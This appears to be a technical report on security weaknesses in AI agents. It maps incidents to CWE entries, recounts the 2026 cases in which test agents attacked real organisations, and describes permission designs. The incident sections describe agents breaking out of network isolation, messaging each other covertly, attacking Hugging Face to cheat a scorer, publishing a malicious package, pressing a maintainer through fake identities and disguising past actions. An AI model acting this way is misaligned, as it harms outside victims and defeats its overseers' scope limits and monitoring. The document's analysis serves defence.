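A second route to the bank could be classified as either CWE-424 or CWE-638, "Not Using Complete Mediation", which the catalogue places under CWE-862. Complete mediation means checking every access to a resource, every time. An engineer would find the unchecked route from either label.

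Missing authorization has already occurred in real AI products. MITRE's *CWE-862* lists a chatbot plugin for the website software WordPress that did not check authorization at one of its interfaces. This allowed people to retrieve an API key, a secret that gives software access to a service.

The Replit deletion needs both CWE-250, for the agent's unneeded permission to delete production data, and CWE-653, for the database that development and production shared. Replit's later design addresses both weaknesses.

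### A worked example from OpenClaw

Reports from users are often much vaguer than an owner's logs. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) applies CWE labels to public reports about OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's messages. One report, a Reddit post labelled R004, describes a setup with an open gateway (the interface through which people and other programs reach the agent), a disabled sandbox, credentials stored as plain text and no audit log.

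Akhond and colleagues labelled the open gateway CWE-284 because it had no access management. An owner could choose a narrower label by inspecting the configuration to see how the gateway handled connections. CWE-306, "Missing Authentication for Critical Function", would fit if the gateway didn't authenticate callers, and CWE-862 would fit if it identified them but didn't check what they were allowed to do. Reddit posts often leave out such details, so the researchers kept the broader labels where necessary.

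The plain-text credentials fit CWE-522, "Insufficiently Protected Credentials", the most frequent label in the study's group for secrets. CWE-521 applies to weak requirements for passwords or pairing codes. An analyst should add it only if a report describes such requirements, because a password can be strong even if it is stored in plain text.

The disabled sandbox belongs under CWE-693, and CWE-653 is the closest entry in the table. OpenClaw evidently had a sandbox, but this deployment wasn't using it. If the owner switched it off, the owner can switch it back on, but if the software came with it off, the developer should change the default for everyone.

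The study classifies the missing audit log as CWE-778, "Insufficient Logging". A log would not have blocked any tool call, but without one, as the post warns, "you won't know what happened", because an owner can't reconstruct which calls the agent made.

These four findings are separate weaknesses, because fixing any one of them would leave the other three in place. But they could make each other worse. An intruder who reached the open gateway might get the agent to read the stored credentials, with no sandbox to restrict the agent and no log to record what it did. In the catalogue, a chain is a set of weaknesses that someone can exploit one after another. The post is evidence that the conditions for such a chain existed, but not that anyone exploited them.

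### What OpenClaw's users and developers reported

The York researchers collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026, from 13 forums about OpenClaw and related topics. Two language models filtered the posts, and the researchers manually reviewed 1,218 posts that both models flagged. Of these, 162 described concrete security concerns. The researchers also reviewed 358 issues tagged security-related in OpenClaw's official GitHub repository, where developers track bugs, and kept 180 of them.

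Two people reviewed each item independently, and a third resolved their disagreements. The reviewers agreed exactly on 96.6% of items across the study's three review tasks. They identified 521 instances of 59 types of weakness, which the study sorts into eight groups.

| Group | Instances | Share | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | CWE-284, Improper Access Control |
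| Exposure of data | 96 | 18.4% | CWE-200, Sensitive Information Exposure |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | CWE-20, Improper Input Validation |
| Execution of untrusted code | 61 | 11.7% | CWE-829, Untrusted Control Sphere |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | CWE-522, Insufficiently Protected Credentials |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | CWE-918, Server-Side Request Forgery |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | CWE-400, Uncontrolled Resource Consumption |
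| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | CWE-693, Protection Mechanism Failure |

The Access group includes exposed gateways, weak authentication and agents that acted beyond their permissions. One user who had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram reported that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

These reports are not confirmed vulnerabilities. Akhond and colleagues labelled a report with a type of weakness when it contained evidence of it, but they did not independently test whether anyone could exploit it. The percentages are shares of labels, so they don't measure how often OpenClaw agents fail. Reddit posts also carry more weight than GitHub issues because they average about two labels each, while issues average just over one.

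The filter may have missed some reports. The researchers checked 200 random posts that both models had rejected and found none relevant. On its own, that result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, the filter would have missed some 360 reports among the roughly 24,000 posts it dropped, more than twice as many as the study found.

The resource and monitoring weaknesses matter despite their low shares. In one resource report, an agent used about two million tokens overnight, and people are unlikely to complain about a missing log until they need it. Reddit users also recommended monitoring more often than they reported its absence. Of the 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer that the researchers extracted from comments, 14% concerned monitoring, auditing and runtime defence. Access control and least privilege came first, with 27%.

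The study is the closest published comparison for the three-entry mapping, but supports only part of it. Both use CWE-284 for access. The study's leading label for weak monitoring is CWE-693, which the mapping uses for failed barriers such as sandboxes. For resource problems, the study's leading label is CWE-400, while the mapping uses CWE-799. CWE-400 makes sense there because the OpenClaw reports in that group mostly concern what agents consumed.

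### Authorised agents and failures without an attacker

CWE-284 refers to an "unauthorized actor", but a rogue agent often has a valid credential and permission for the call that caused harm. A literal reading would therefore exclude the most common kind of specification failure.

However, one of the entry's examples is an administrator who gives a guest user administrator powers. The system would regard that guest as authorised, so the example belongs under CWE-284 only if "unauthorized" means outside the policy that the owner should have set. On that reading, an agent with too much permission belongs there as well, though the match is still imperfect. In a maintenance note that GCVE reproduces, the catalogue's editors write that CWE-284 "needs more work" and list "Group can perform undesired actions" as a possible subcategory. That phrase describes an authorised but rogue agent better than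 the current definition does.

Under this broader reading, CWE-284 should still apply only where a practical permission rule could have refused the call. Otherwise every unwanted result, such as the bad relevance scores from Snyk's fictional Indexer, would count as an access-control failure. A composed escalation is a borderline case because the rule that refused it would have to depend on earlier calls.

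CWE-693 refers to "directed attacks", which raises a similar objection, because nobody attacked the assistant that looked for a place in a full fitness class. But a weakness is a condition of the software, so a route without a check is unprotected whether an attacker, a confused model or a determined model uses it. This argument is strongest for missing and ignored protection mechanisms. It is weaker for insufficient ones, because the entry defines sufficiency in terms of attacks, and a safeguard that keeps strangers out may not stop an agent that already has a credential.

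The narrower entries largely avoid both problems. CWE-862 refers to "an actor", and CWE-250 applies whenever an operation runs with more privilege than it needs. Neither definition requires an attacker. This is another reason not to use the pillars as final labels.

None of these CWE entries records why the agent proposed the call. Akhond and colleagues found that CWE labels alone did not fully explain why ordinary weaknesses became risky in OpenClaw, so they added six mechanisms specific to agents. In one of these, "tool-mediated privilege expansion", the model selects a tool with broader privileges than the request requires, as many models did in the ToolPrivBench tests. An incident record can likewise keep the cause and the CWE label in separate fields.

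### What changed in CWE 4.20 and 5.0

CWE 4.20, released on 30 April 2026, added a view, or selection of entries, called "Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products", which groups 17 existing weaknesses. Four are specific to AI, and the other 13, including CWE-250 and CWE-862, are general software flaws that often appear in AI products. The view leaves out CWE-284, CWE-693 and CWE-799, as well as CWE-400 and CWE-770, so it has no entry dedicated to excessive repetition or runaway spending.

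Two of the AI-specific entries are useful for agents. CWE-1427 covers prompts built from outside data in such a way that the model can't distinguish user input from the developer's instructions, which is the weakness behind prompt injection. CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", covers a product that uses a generative model but doesn't adequately check that the model's outputs comply with the intended policy. The definition doesn't mention an attacker, and a harness that executes any tool call the model proposes would qualify.

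CWE-1426 could apply to almost any rogue agent, which limits its value. An engineer who reads it would know to check the model's output, but not which permission was too wide or which route lacked a check. An owner will usually learn more by pairing it with one of the narrower entries in the table. For the agent that published its user's private repositories after reading a malicious instruction, the owner could reasonably record CWE-1427 for the injection and CWE-250 for the token that could read every repository.

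In its notes on the AI view, MITRE acknowledges that it is still difficult to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. It also says that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities ultimately result from weaknesses common to most kinds of software. This supports using older entries for agents, though not any particular set of them.

CWE 5.0 followed on 28 October 2026. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), it added 16 weaknesses, deprecated three and brought the total to 956. One of the new entries, CWE-1461, concerns differences between a hardware design's simulated behaviour and its implementation. An owner classifying an agent incident should check the other 15 new entries before choosing an older one.

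The announcement explains one change for AI in detail. Editors can now specify in an entry the phase of an AI system's development at which a weakness arises, and the phase at which a remedy or detection method applies. Before, they had to use the phases of ordinary software development, which don't always suit AI.

Entries can now also state their dimensions explicitly. The new version of CWE-862 lists its behaviour as "Authorization" and the property of that behaviour as "Missing", and its link to CWE-285 shows that the broader entry has the property "Improper" instead. This makes step 3 of the procedure easier because an analyst can see which additional fact the narrower label requires. For CWE-862, the log or the code has to show that no check took place.

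The release also renamed "categories", which group related weaknesses, to "groupings", because people confused them with classes. Neither groupings nor views are weaknesses, so they can't be used to label an incident. For tools that can't yet read the new format, MITRE released a parallel version, CWE 4.21, on the same day. Since there are two current versions and definitions can change, an incident record should include the CWE version with the label.

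## The test-environment breaches of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in their security tests had acted against real organisations. The tests measure how well a model can break into computer systems. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent attacks a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. These agents have permission to attack, so the most important limit is which systems they may attack.

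The testers turned off some of the safeguards used in the public products to measure the models' full ability. These included classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests and actions.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report describes an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The instructions told each agent to use only that flaw and warned that any other approach would count as a failure, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

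Each agent ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access and installed software through an internal package service that many agents shared. Agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used them to reach the internet. They also used the service to leave messages for each other, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation.

METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

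Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. Within hours they had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. On METR's account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get around this check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

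Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused a user's account at an unnamed storage company and an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

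METR's investigation had limits. Three researchers, one of them from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. Most were too long to read in full, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse them. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the following account of the response rests mainly on OpenAI's report.

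### The missed warnings at OpenAI

Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages through the package service. A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

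The agents used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found that agents had taken it over. The responders took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version with the known flaws blocked. Security tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through the rebuilt service. On 11 July, two weeks after the first ExploitGym alert, they broke into Hugging Face.

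Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July a further alert, about OpenAI's infrastructure, led responders back to ExploitGym. They began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and connected the agents to the intrusion. This was 23 days after the earlier alert that staff had judged no reason to stop. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

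The scanning on 27 June went beyond the agents' assigned targets into OpenAI's research network, though it could easily be mistaken for a false alarm because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. If a rule had ended any run in which an agent attacked a system outside its task, the on-call staff would not have had to decide whether to stop it. The repair in July was also too narrow, because it closed the flaws that responders had found but left the same service as a possible route out.

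OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It says that in early July its incident response leaders did not know about the agents' message exchange or understand its significance.

OpenAI has since removed the package service from the environment where these agents ran. It now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with two independent layers of network restrictions. It has also expanded the software that monitors models' written reasoning and actions during training and testing. If the software raises a severe alert and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June the default was to let the run continue, and it did because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

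OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But staff had already received an alert two weeks before the breach, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than the new monitoring.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own tests for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different version of Claude and a different victim. All involved test environments run by Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv.

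Each agent's task was a capture-the-flag exercise. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but didn't limit where the agent could look for the flag. The agents actually had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

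In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software registry, which it mistakenly believed was part of the simulation. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude then used the company's credentials to get into more of its infrastructure.

In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application.

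Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the victims. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the logs for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its report hadn't noticed anything either.

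Anthropic says it will expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them and check its vendors more rigorously. It also acknowledges that a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases call for different technical fixes. OpenAI had isolated its agents, and its network controls blocked a direct attempt to reach the internet before an agent found another route. Anthropic's test environment did not block internet access. An engineer would have discovered this by trying to open an outside web page from the environment before the runs began. The same check could have missed the problem at OpenAI, because the direct route was closed. OpenAI needed someone to test the indirect routes, and a second barrier in case an agent got through one of them.

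### OpenAI's models at Irregular

On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from its test environment. OpenAI (2026) explained on 4 August that the agents had been instructed to find hidden information in a simulated environment and told that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the name of a fictional target matched a real domain. One model broke into the real website through a basic security flaw and used credentials it found to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

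This case overlaps with Anthropic's. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the disclosed incidents, including the attack by Opus 4.7, to a single test scenario in which the agent had to help a dishonest employee get into a company's production database. The agent's instructions included the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network, which were enough to find the right system. Most runs stayed in the simulation, but in a handful the agent targeted the real domain, usually after hundreds of steps.

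Irregular has disabled the scenario and expanded manual review of what models do in its tests. It also plans to check fictional names again before each run, since someone may register a matching domain after Irregular writes the scenario. Rechecking is sensible, but a closed network would have made the matching name harmless.

The company says the disclosures are "not materially separate incidents" because they share a cause. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Meta disclosed a similar breach and that Irregular has not said how many incidents there were. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the outlet that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The number of incidents matters because each victim has its own damage to repair, though engineers looking for the fault may only need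 to know the shared cause.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security challenge, using seven models and two simulated networks. The agents had to break into connected practice systems and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, whose models were among those tested, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope.

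AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but it hadn't told them what they were allowed to do online. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

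No agent broke out of the sandbox or tried to. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) rightly warns against confusing this kind of out-of-scope behaviour with a sandbox escape. A stronger sandbox would not have helped, because the agents reached outside it through access that AISI had given them.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Later that day AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

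The hour is measured from the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so agents had been active for up to three days before anyone noticed. Like OpenAI, AISI relied on general security monitoring and had no system watching the test itself. AISI was much better than OpenAI at acting on the alert, but its decision was also easier than the one OpenAI's staff faced on 27 June, because reviewers quickly found an attack on a real public project, and OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier had shown how serious such behaviour could become.

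AISI is now building finer network controls into these tests, and staff will have to justify internet access each time. It is also adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test, as well as checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

### Classifying the four cases

The table uses the terms and weakness labels from the earlier sections. The labels are interpretations, because none of the organisations published CWE classifications in these reports.

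| Case | Boundary | Type of failure | Closest CWE entry | What would have held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Network isolation existed, but a shared service offered a way around it | Enforcement failure | CWE-424 (alternate path), with CWE-653 (isolation) for the contact between agents | A package service with no route to the internet, and an independent network block behind it |
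| Anthropic's three incidents | Network isolation was absent, although the prompt said there was no internet | Specification failure | CWE-653 (isolation) | A closed network, tested before the runs |
| AISI | Internet access was open on purpose, with no technical limit on its use | Specification failure | CWE-250 (unnecessary privileges) | A connection that allowed only downloads from approved sites |
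| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Network isolation was absent, as in Anthropic's case | Specification failure | CWE-653 (isolation) | The same closed network |

The network was set up to allow the connections, so the Irregular cases count as specification failures even though the prompt falsely stated that there was no internet access.

OpenAI's case also includes a smaller specification failure. The ordinary permissions for installing packages also let agents leave messages for each other without exploiting a flaw. A separate package service for each agent would have prevented this.

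### Configuration errors or models that should have stopped

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. Irregular goes further, saying that its incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any specific model. This view is well supported, because models from competing companies attacked the same real domain in the same faulty scenario, and closing the network would have prevented all of those attacks. The prompt also gave the models a reason to dismiss evidence that a target was real, since security tests often contain realistic details.

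The opposing view is that the models should have stopped once that evidence appeared. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company's systems were real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026.

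The research model behaved better. When it found that the system it had broken into was unconnected to the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and ended the attack. So a model given a false statement in its prompt won't necessarily carry on. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, and the three models faced different scenarios. The research model also stopped only after scanning thousands of systems and compromising one, which is too late for its judgement to serve as a boundary.

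Configuration explains much less of the Hugging Face case. METR found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task but joined it because they expected it to help the other agents cheat the scoring. OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without access to the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. This kind of unauthorised probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. People made these training choices too, but closing a network connection won't undo the training's effect on the model.

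AISI reports that in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI can't say whether or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Both explanations are therefore partly right, but anyone running an agent should fix the configuration first, because a closed network protects against any model, whatever the model concludes about its surroundings. The model's behaviour matters most when the configuration fails, because it then determines how much damage follows.

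### What the reduced safeguards mean for ordinary use

These tests don't show how often publicly available agents attack outsiders. OpenAI's products use classifiers, detailed instructions and automatic review of risky tool calls, but its agents in the Hugging Face case ran without them. Anthropic's models had their usual safety training, but not the classifiers and monitoring. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

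After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with the harness and instructions from OpenAI's products could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. In preliminary tests on runs from the incident, the automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did. METR thought OpenAI's classifiers would probably have stopped many of the actions, but it didn't test this, so most of the evidence comes from the companies whose products are in question.

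Even if these figures are right, they apply only to hacking. The Replit deletion and the loss of Summer Yue's emails happened in ordinary use, through tool calls that the agents had permission to make. A filter for cyberattacks would be unlikely to block an agent from deleting an email.

Reduced safeguards are also fairly normal within the companies themselves. OpenAI says its research workloads often lack the protections it applies to its products. Without those protections, only the sandbox and network controls are left to stop a model, so a test with fewer safeguards needs stricter containment than a public product. In these cases, the containment was either missing or had a gap.

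### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office sent the requests because it considered the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

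As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations to begin in December or January. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

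The Act may not apply, because it exempts research and the agents were undergoing tests. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers them.

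## Deciding what an agent may do

Replit's agent could delete production data, Summer Yue's could delete her email, and the agents in AISI's tests could use the open internet for much more than downloads. In each case, someone could have set narrower permissions before the agent started work.

For example, an online shop might want its support agent to answer a customer's questions about their current order and to refund up to $50 if something has gone wrong with it. Everything else is outside the agent's intended scope.

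### A procedure for setting permissions

The owner can work through six steps:

1. List the actions the task needs, starting from the task and not from the tools that happen to be available. The support agent has to read one order, reply to the customer and sometimes issue a refund.
2. Mark the actions that nobody can undo. The shop will struggle to recover a refund once it has paid it. Reading an order looks harmless, but if the agent shows the order to the wrong person, the shop can't take the disclosure back.
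3. Grant the narrowest access that is enough for each action. Irreversible actions need the tightest limits, and the most harmful ones need a person's approval each time.
4. Set an expiry. The agent's access to an order can end when the conversation does.
5. Name who may widen the permissions. A shift manager might approve a refund above $50. The agent can ask for one, but neither the agent nor the customer can approve it.
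6. Review which permissions go unused, and remove them.

Unused permissions are very common. In their paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud services, which found that accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permission than they needed.

Usage figures alone can't determine which permissions an agent should have. A tool for handling product recalls may go unused for a year and then become essential. Frequent use shows that an agent often needs a permission, but granting that permission for a few minutes at a time may still be safer.

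The owner should also repeat the review whenever the agent's tools change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent approved to read a calendar. If someone later connects it to email or payments, it can do far more than anyone approved, even though its code hasn't changed.

### The five levels of a grant

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which an owner can narrow an agent's permissions. The broadest level limits which tools the agent can see. The next limits the agent to the tools it needs for the current step. For example, the refund tool can be on the support agent's list but stay unavailable until the agent has looked up the order.

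The third level is the arguments of a call, such as the order number, the amount and the account that receives the money. Most of the protection in this example comes from this level, because permission to "issue refunds" doesn't by itself limit a refund to $50.

The fourth is how much data a tool returns. An order record may include a home address and a phone number, but the agent needs neither to explain a late delivery. If the server leaves them out, the agent can't disclose them by mistake.

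The last level is the access a sub-agent inherits when the agent delegates part of its work. A sub-agent that summarises the conversation needs the text but not the refund tool.

| Level | Broad grant | Narrow grant |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Everything in the shop's admin system | Order lookup, refund and reply |
| Current step | Any tool at any time | Refund only after an order lookup |
| Arguments | Any order, amount and account | This customer's current order, up to $50 in total, back to the original card |
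| Data returned | The full customer record | Items, prices and delivery status |
| Sub-agents | Inherit every tool | Receive the conversation text and no tools |

The two grants work equally well while the agent makes no mistakes. They differ when something goes wrong:

| Error | Result with the broad grant | Result with the narrow grant |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mixes up two order numbers | It sees a stranger's order and may describe it to the customer | The server refuses the lookup |
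| A customer's message contains an instruction to refund $900 | The shop pays $900 | The server refuses the refund |
| The agent tries to clear an error by deleting the order | The order disappears | The agent has no tool for deleting orders |
| The agent repeats a $50 refund | The shop pays again | The server refuses, because the order has reached its total |
| The agent refunds $50 when the customer was owed $5 | The shop loses $45 | The shop loses $45 |

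The last row is the loss the shop accepts by letting the agent decide on refunds. The shop can reduce this loss by lowering the limit, but then a manager has to handle more cases.

A credential can look restricted but still give an agent broad access. One token in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a test of permissions tied to single tasks, names the user and the task and has an expiry date, but doesn't limit which actions the agent can take or what it can act on. A narrower token lists the allowed actions and targets, and the service checks each call against that list. The researchers supplied a reviewed list for each task, and the model couldn't add to it.

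### Why an agent needs its own identity

Many agents run under an employee's login because this is quick to set up. The agent then has all of the employee's permissions, and its actions are logged as the employee's. The company also can't cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

If an agent has its own identity, an organisation can grant and withdraw its permissions separately. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording who operates each agent, who authorised its work, which tools it has, and when its permissions expire. An agent can be registered, active, suspended or retired. The record remains after an agent is retired, so investigators can still find out which agent did what.

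The agent still acts for other people, and its credential should reflect that. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes on-behalf-of tokens, which give an agent no more authority than the user has. The shop could use one for order lookups, so that the agent sees only the orders the customer could see. This wouldn't work for refunds, because customers can't refund themselves. The shop has to grant permission to issue refunds to the agent's own identity.

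A thief could still copy the agent's token. One set-up in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* ties the token to a private key, so a copy is useless without the key. The set-up passed all eight planned checks, including one with a stolen token. But it wouldn't stop a prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still has its key.

None of this helps with agents that the owner doesn't know about, which Surapani and colleagues call shadow agents. Registering an agent has to be easier than giving it a colleague's password because, they warn, burdensome registration encourages staff to create shadow agents.

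### PAuth: permission for one exact action

The shop can write its rules by hand because the support agent's job hardly changes. A general assistant gets a different job with every request, so researchers are trying to derive its permissions from the request itself.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a limitation of OAuth, the standard many websites use to let other programs act on a user's account. An OAuth permission usually covers a type of action, so a user who wants an agent to send Bob $100 has to let it make transfers in general. A finer permission could include the amount, but only if someone knows it in advance, and nobody does when the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a card balance.

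The PAuth system has the bank work out which payment to expect. Suppose a user asks an agent to check their Citi credit card and, if the balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from their Chase account. The user signs the text of the request so that the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy. A language model at each bank translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts from the program, without running it, the exact call that the bank should expect. Chase should expect a transfer of a quarter of the Citi balance to the Citi card, but only if that balance is over $1,000.

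The agent then asks Citi for the balance, and Citi returns $1,200 in a signed record of the value and its origin. The agent attaches this record when it asks Chase for a transfer. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that $1,200 is more than $1,000, divides the balance by four and accepts a payment of exactly $300. If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first.

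The same method can produce the rule that the banking assistant needed for its refund to Alice. In one test task, a user asks the agent to refund $10 that a friend has just sent. The request doesn't name the friend, but the resulting rule allows a $10 payment only to the sender of a matching transaction.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all 634 calls unless the user approved them. When the tasks were fully specified, all 100 went through without further approval. With the original wording, 71 went through and the other 29 led to an approval request because those tasks referred to a file or left out a detail such as a time.

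The paper acknowledges that the tasks favoured PAuth, because most were clear and every necessary tool was available. PAuth also assumes that the user reviews the request carefully before signing it. If a request is ambiguous, the agent's model and the bank's model could misread it in the same way, and the wrong payment would pass the check. Every server involved also has to see the user's request, which reduces privacy.

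PAuth can't replace the shop's own limit, because a customer who asks for a $500 refund has stated exactly what they want, but the shop still needs to refuse it. An owner also can't rely on a general limit alone, because a limit of $500 would let an agent pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

### AgenTRIM: different tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) changes which tools an agent can use as it works. Before deployment, the software reads the agent's code to find its tools. It then prompts the agent to use each one in a controlled environment and checks the log, because a tool's description may be wrong or malicious. By default, it labels a tool low-risk if it only reads data and high-risk if it changes something.

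During the task, the available tools depend on what the agent proposes to do next. If S is the set of tools it proposes, L the set of all low-risk tools and H the set of all high-risk tools, then the set it may use, T, is:

- T = L if every tool in S is low-risk
- T = S if every tool in S is high-risk
- T = L if S contains both kinds

If the support agent proposes an order lookup and a refund together, it gets only the low-risk tools, and the refund has to wait for a later step. A language model then judges each high-risk call. This model receives a summary of the task so far but not the agent's reasoning.

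The filter alone wouldn't stop a bad refund, because an agent that proposes only the refund tool gets that tool. The judge has to catch the error, and it can be wrong too. Its summary draws partly on tool results, which may contain an attacker's text. AgenTRIM also leaves every reading tool available during low-risk steps, so the shop would still need a rule about whose orders the agent can read.

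The researchers tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions that contain prompt injections. Attacks succeeded less often against AgenTRIM than against the four defences that come with the benchmark, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without protection. More attacks succeeded when the researchers removed the judge. The full system took about 1.85 times as long as the unprotected agent and cost about twice as much.

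Betser and colleagues also report a better overall balance of security and usefulness than several newer defences. That comparison is weaker because they took the figures for those defences from other papers rather than running the systems themselves.

### Elastic least privilege: temporary permissions at a cost

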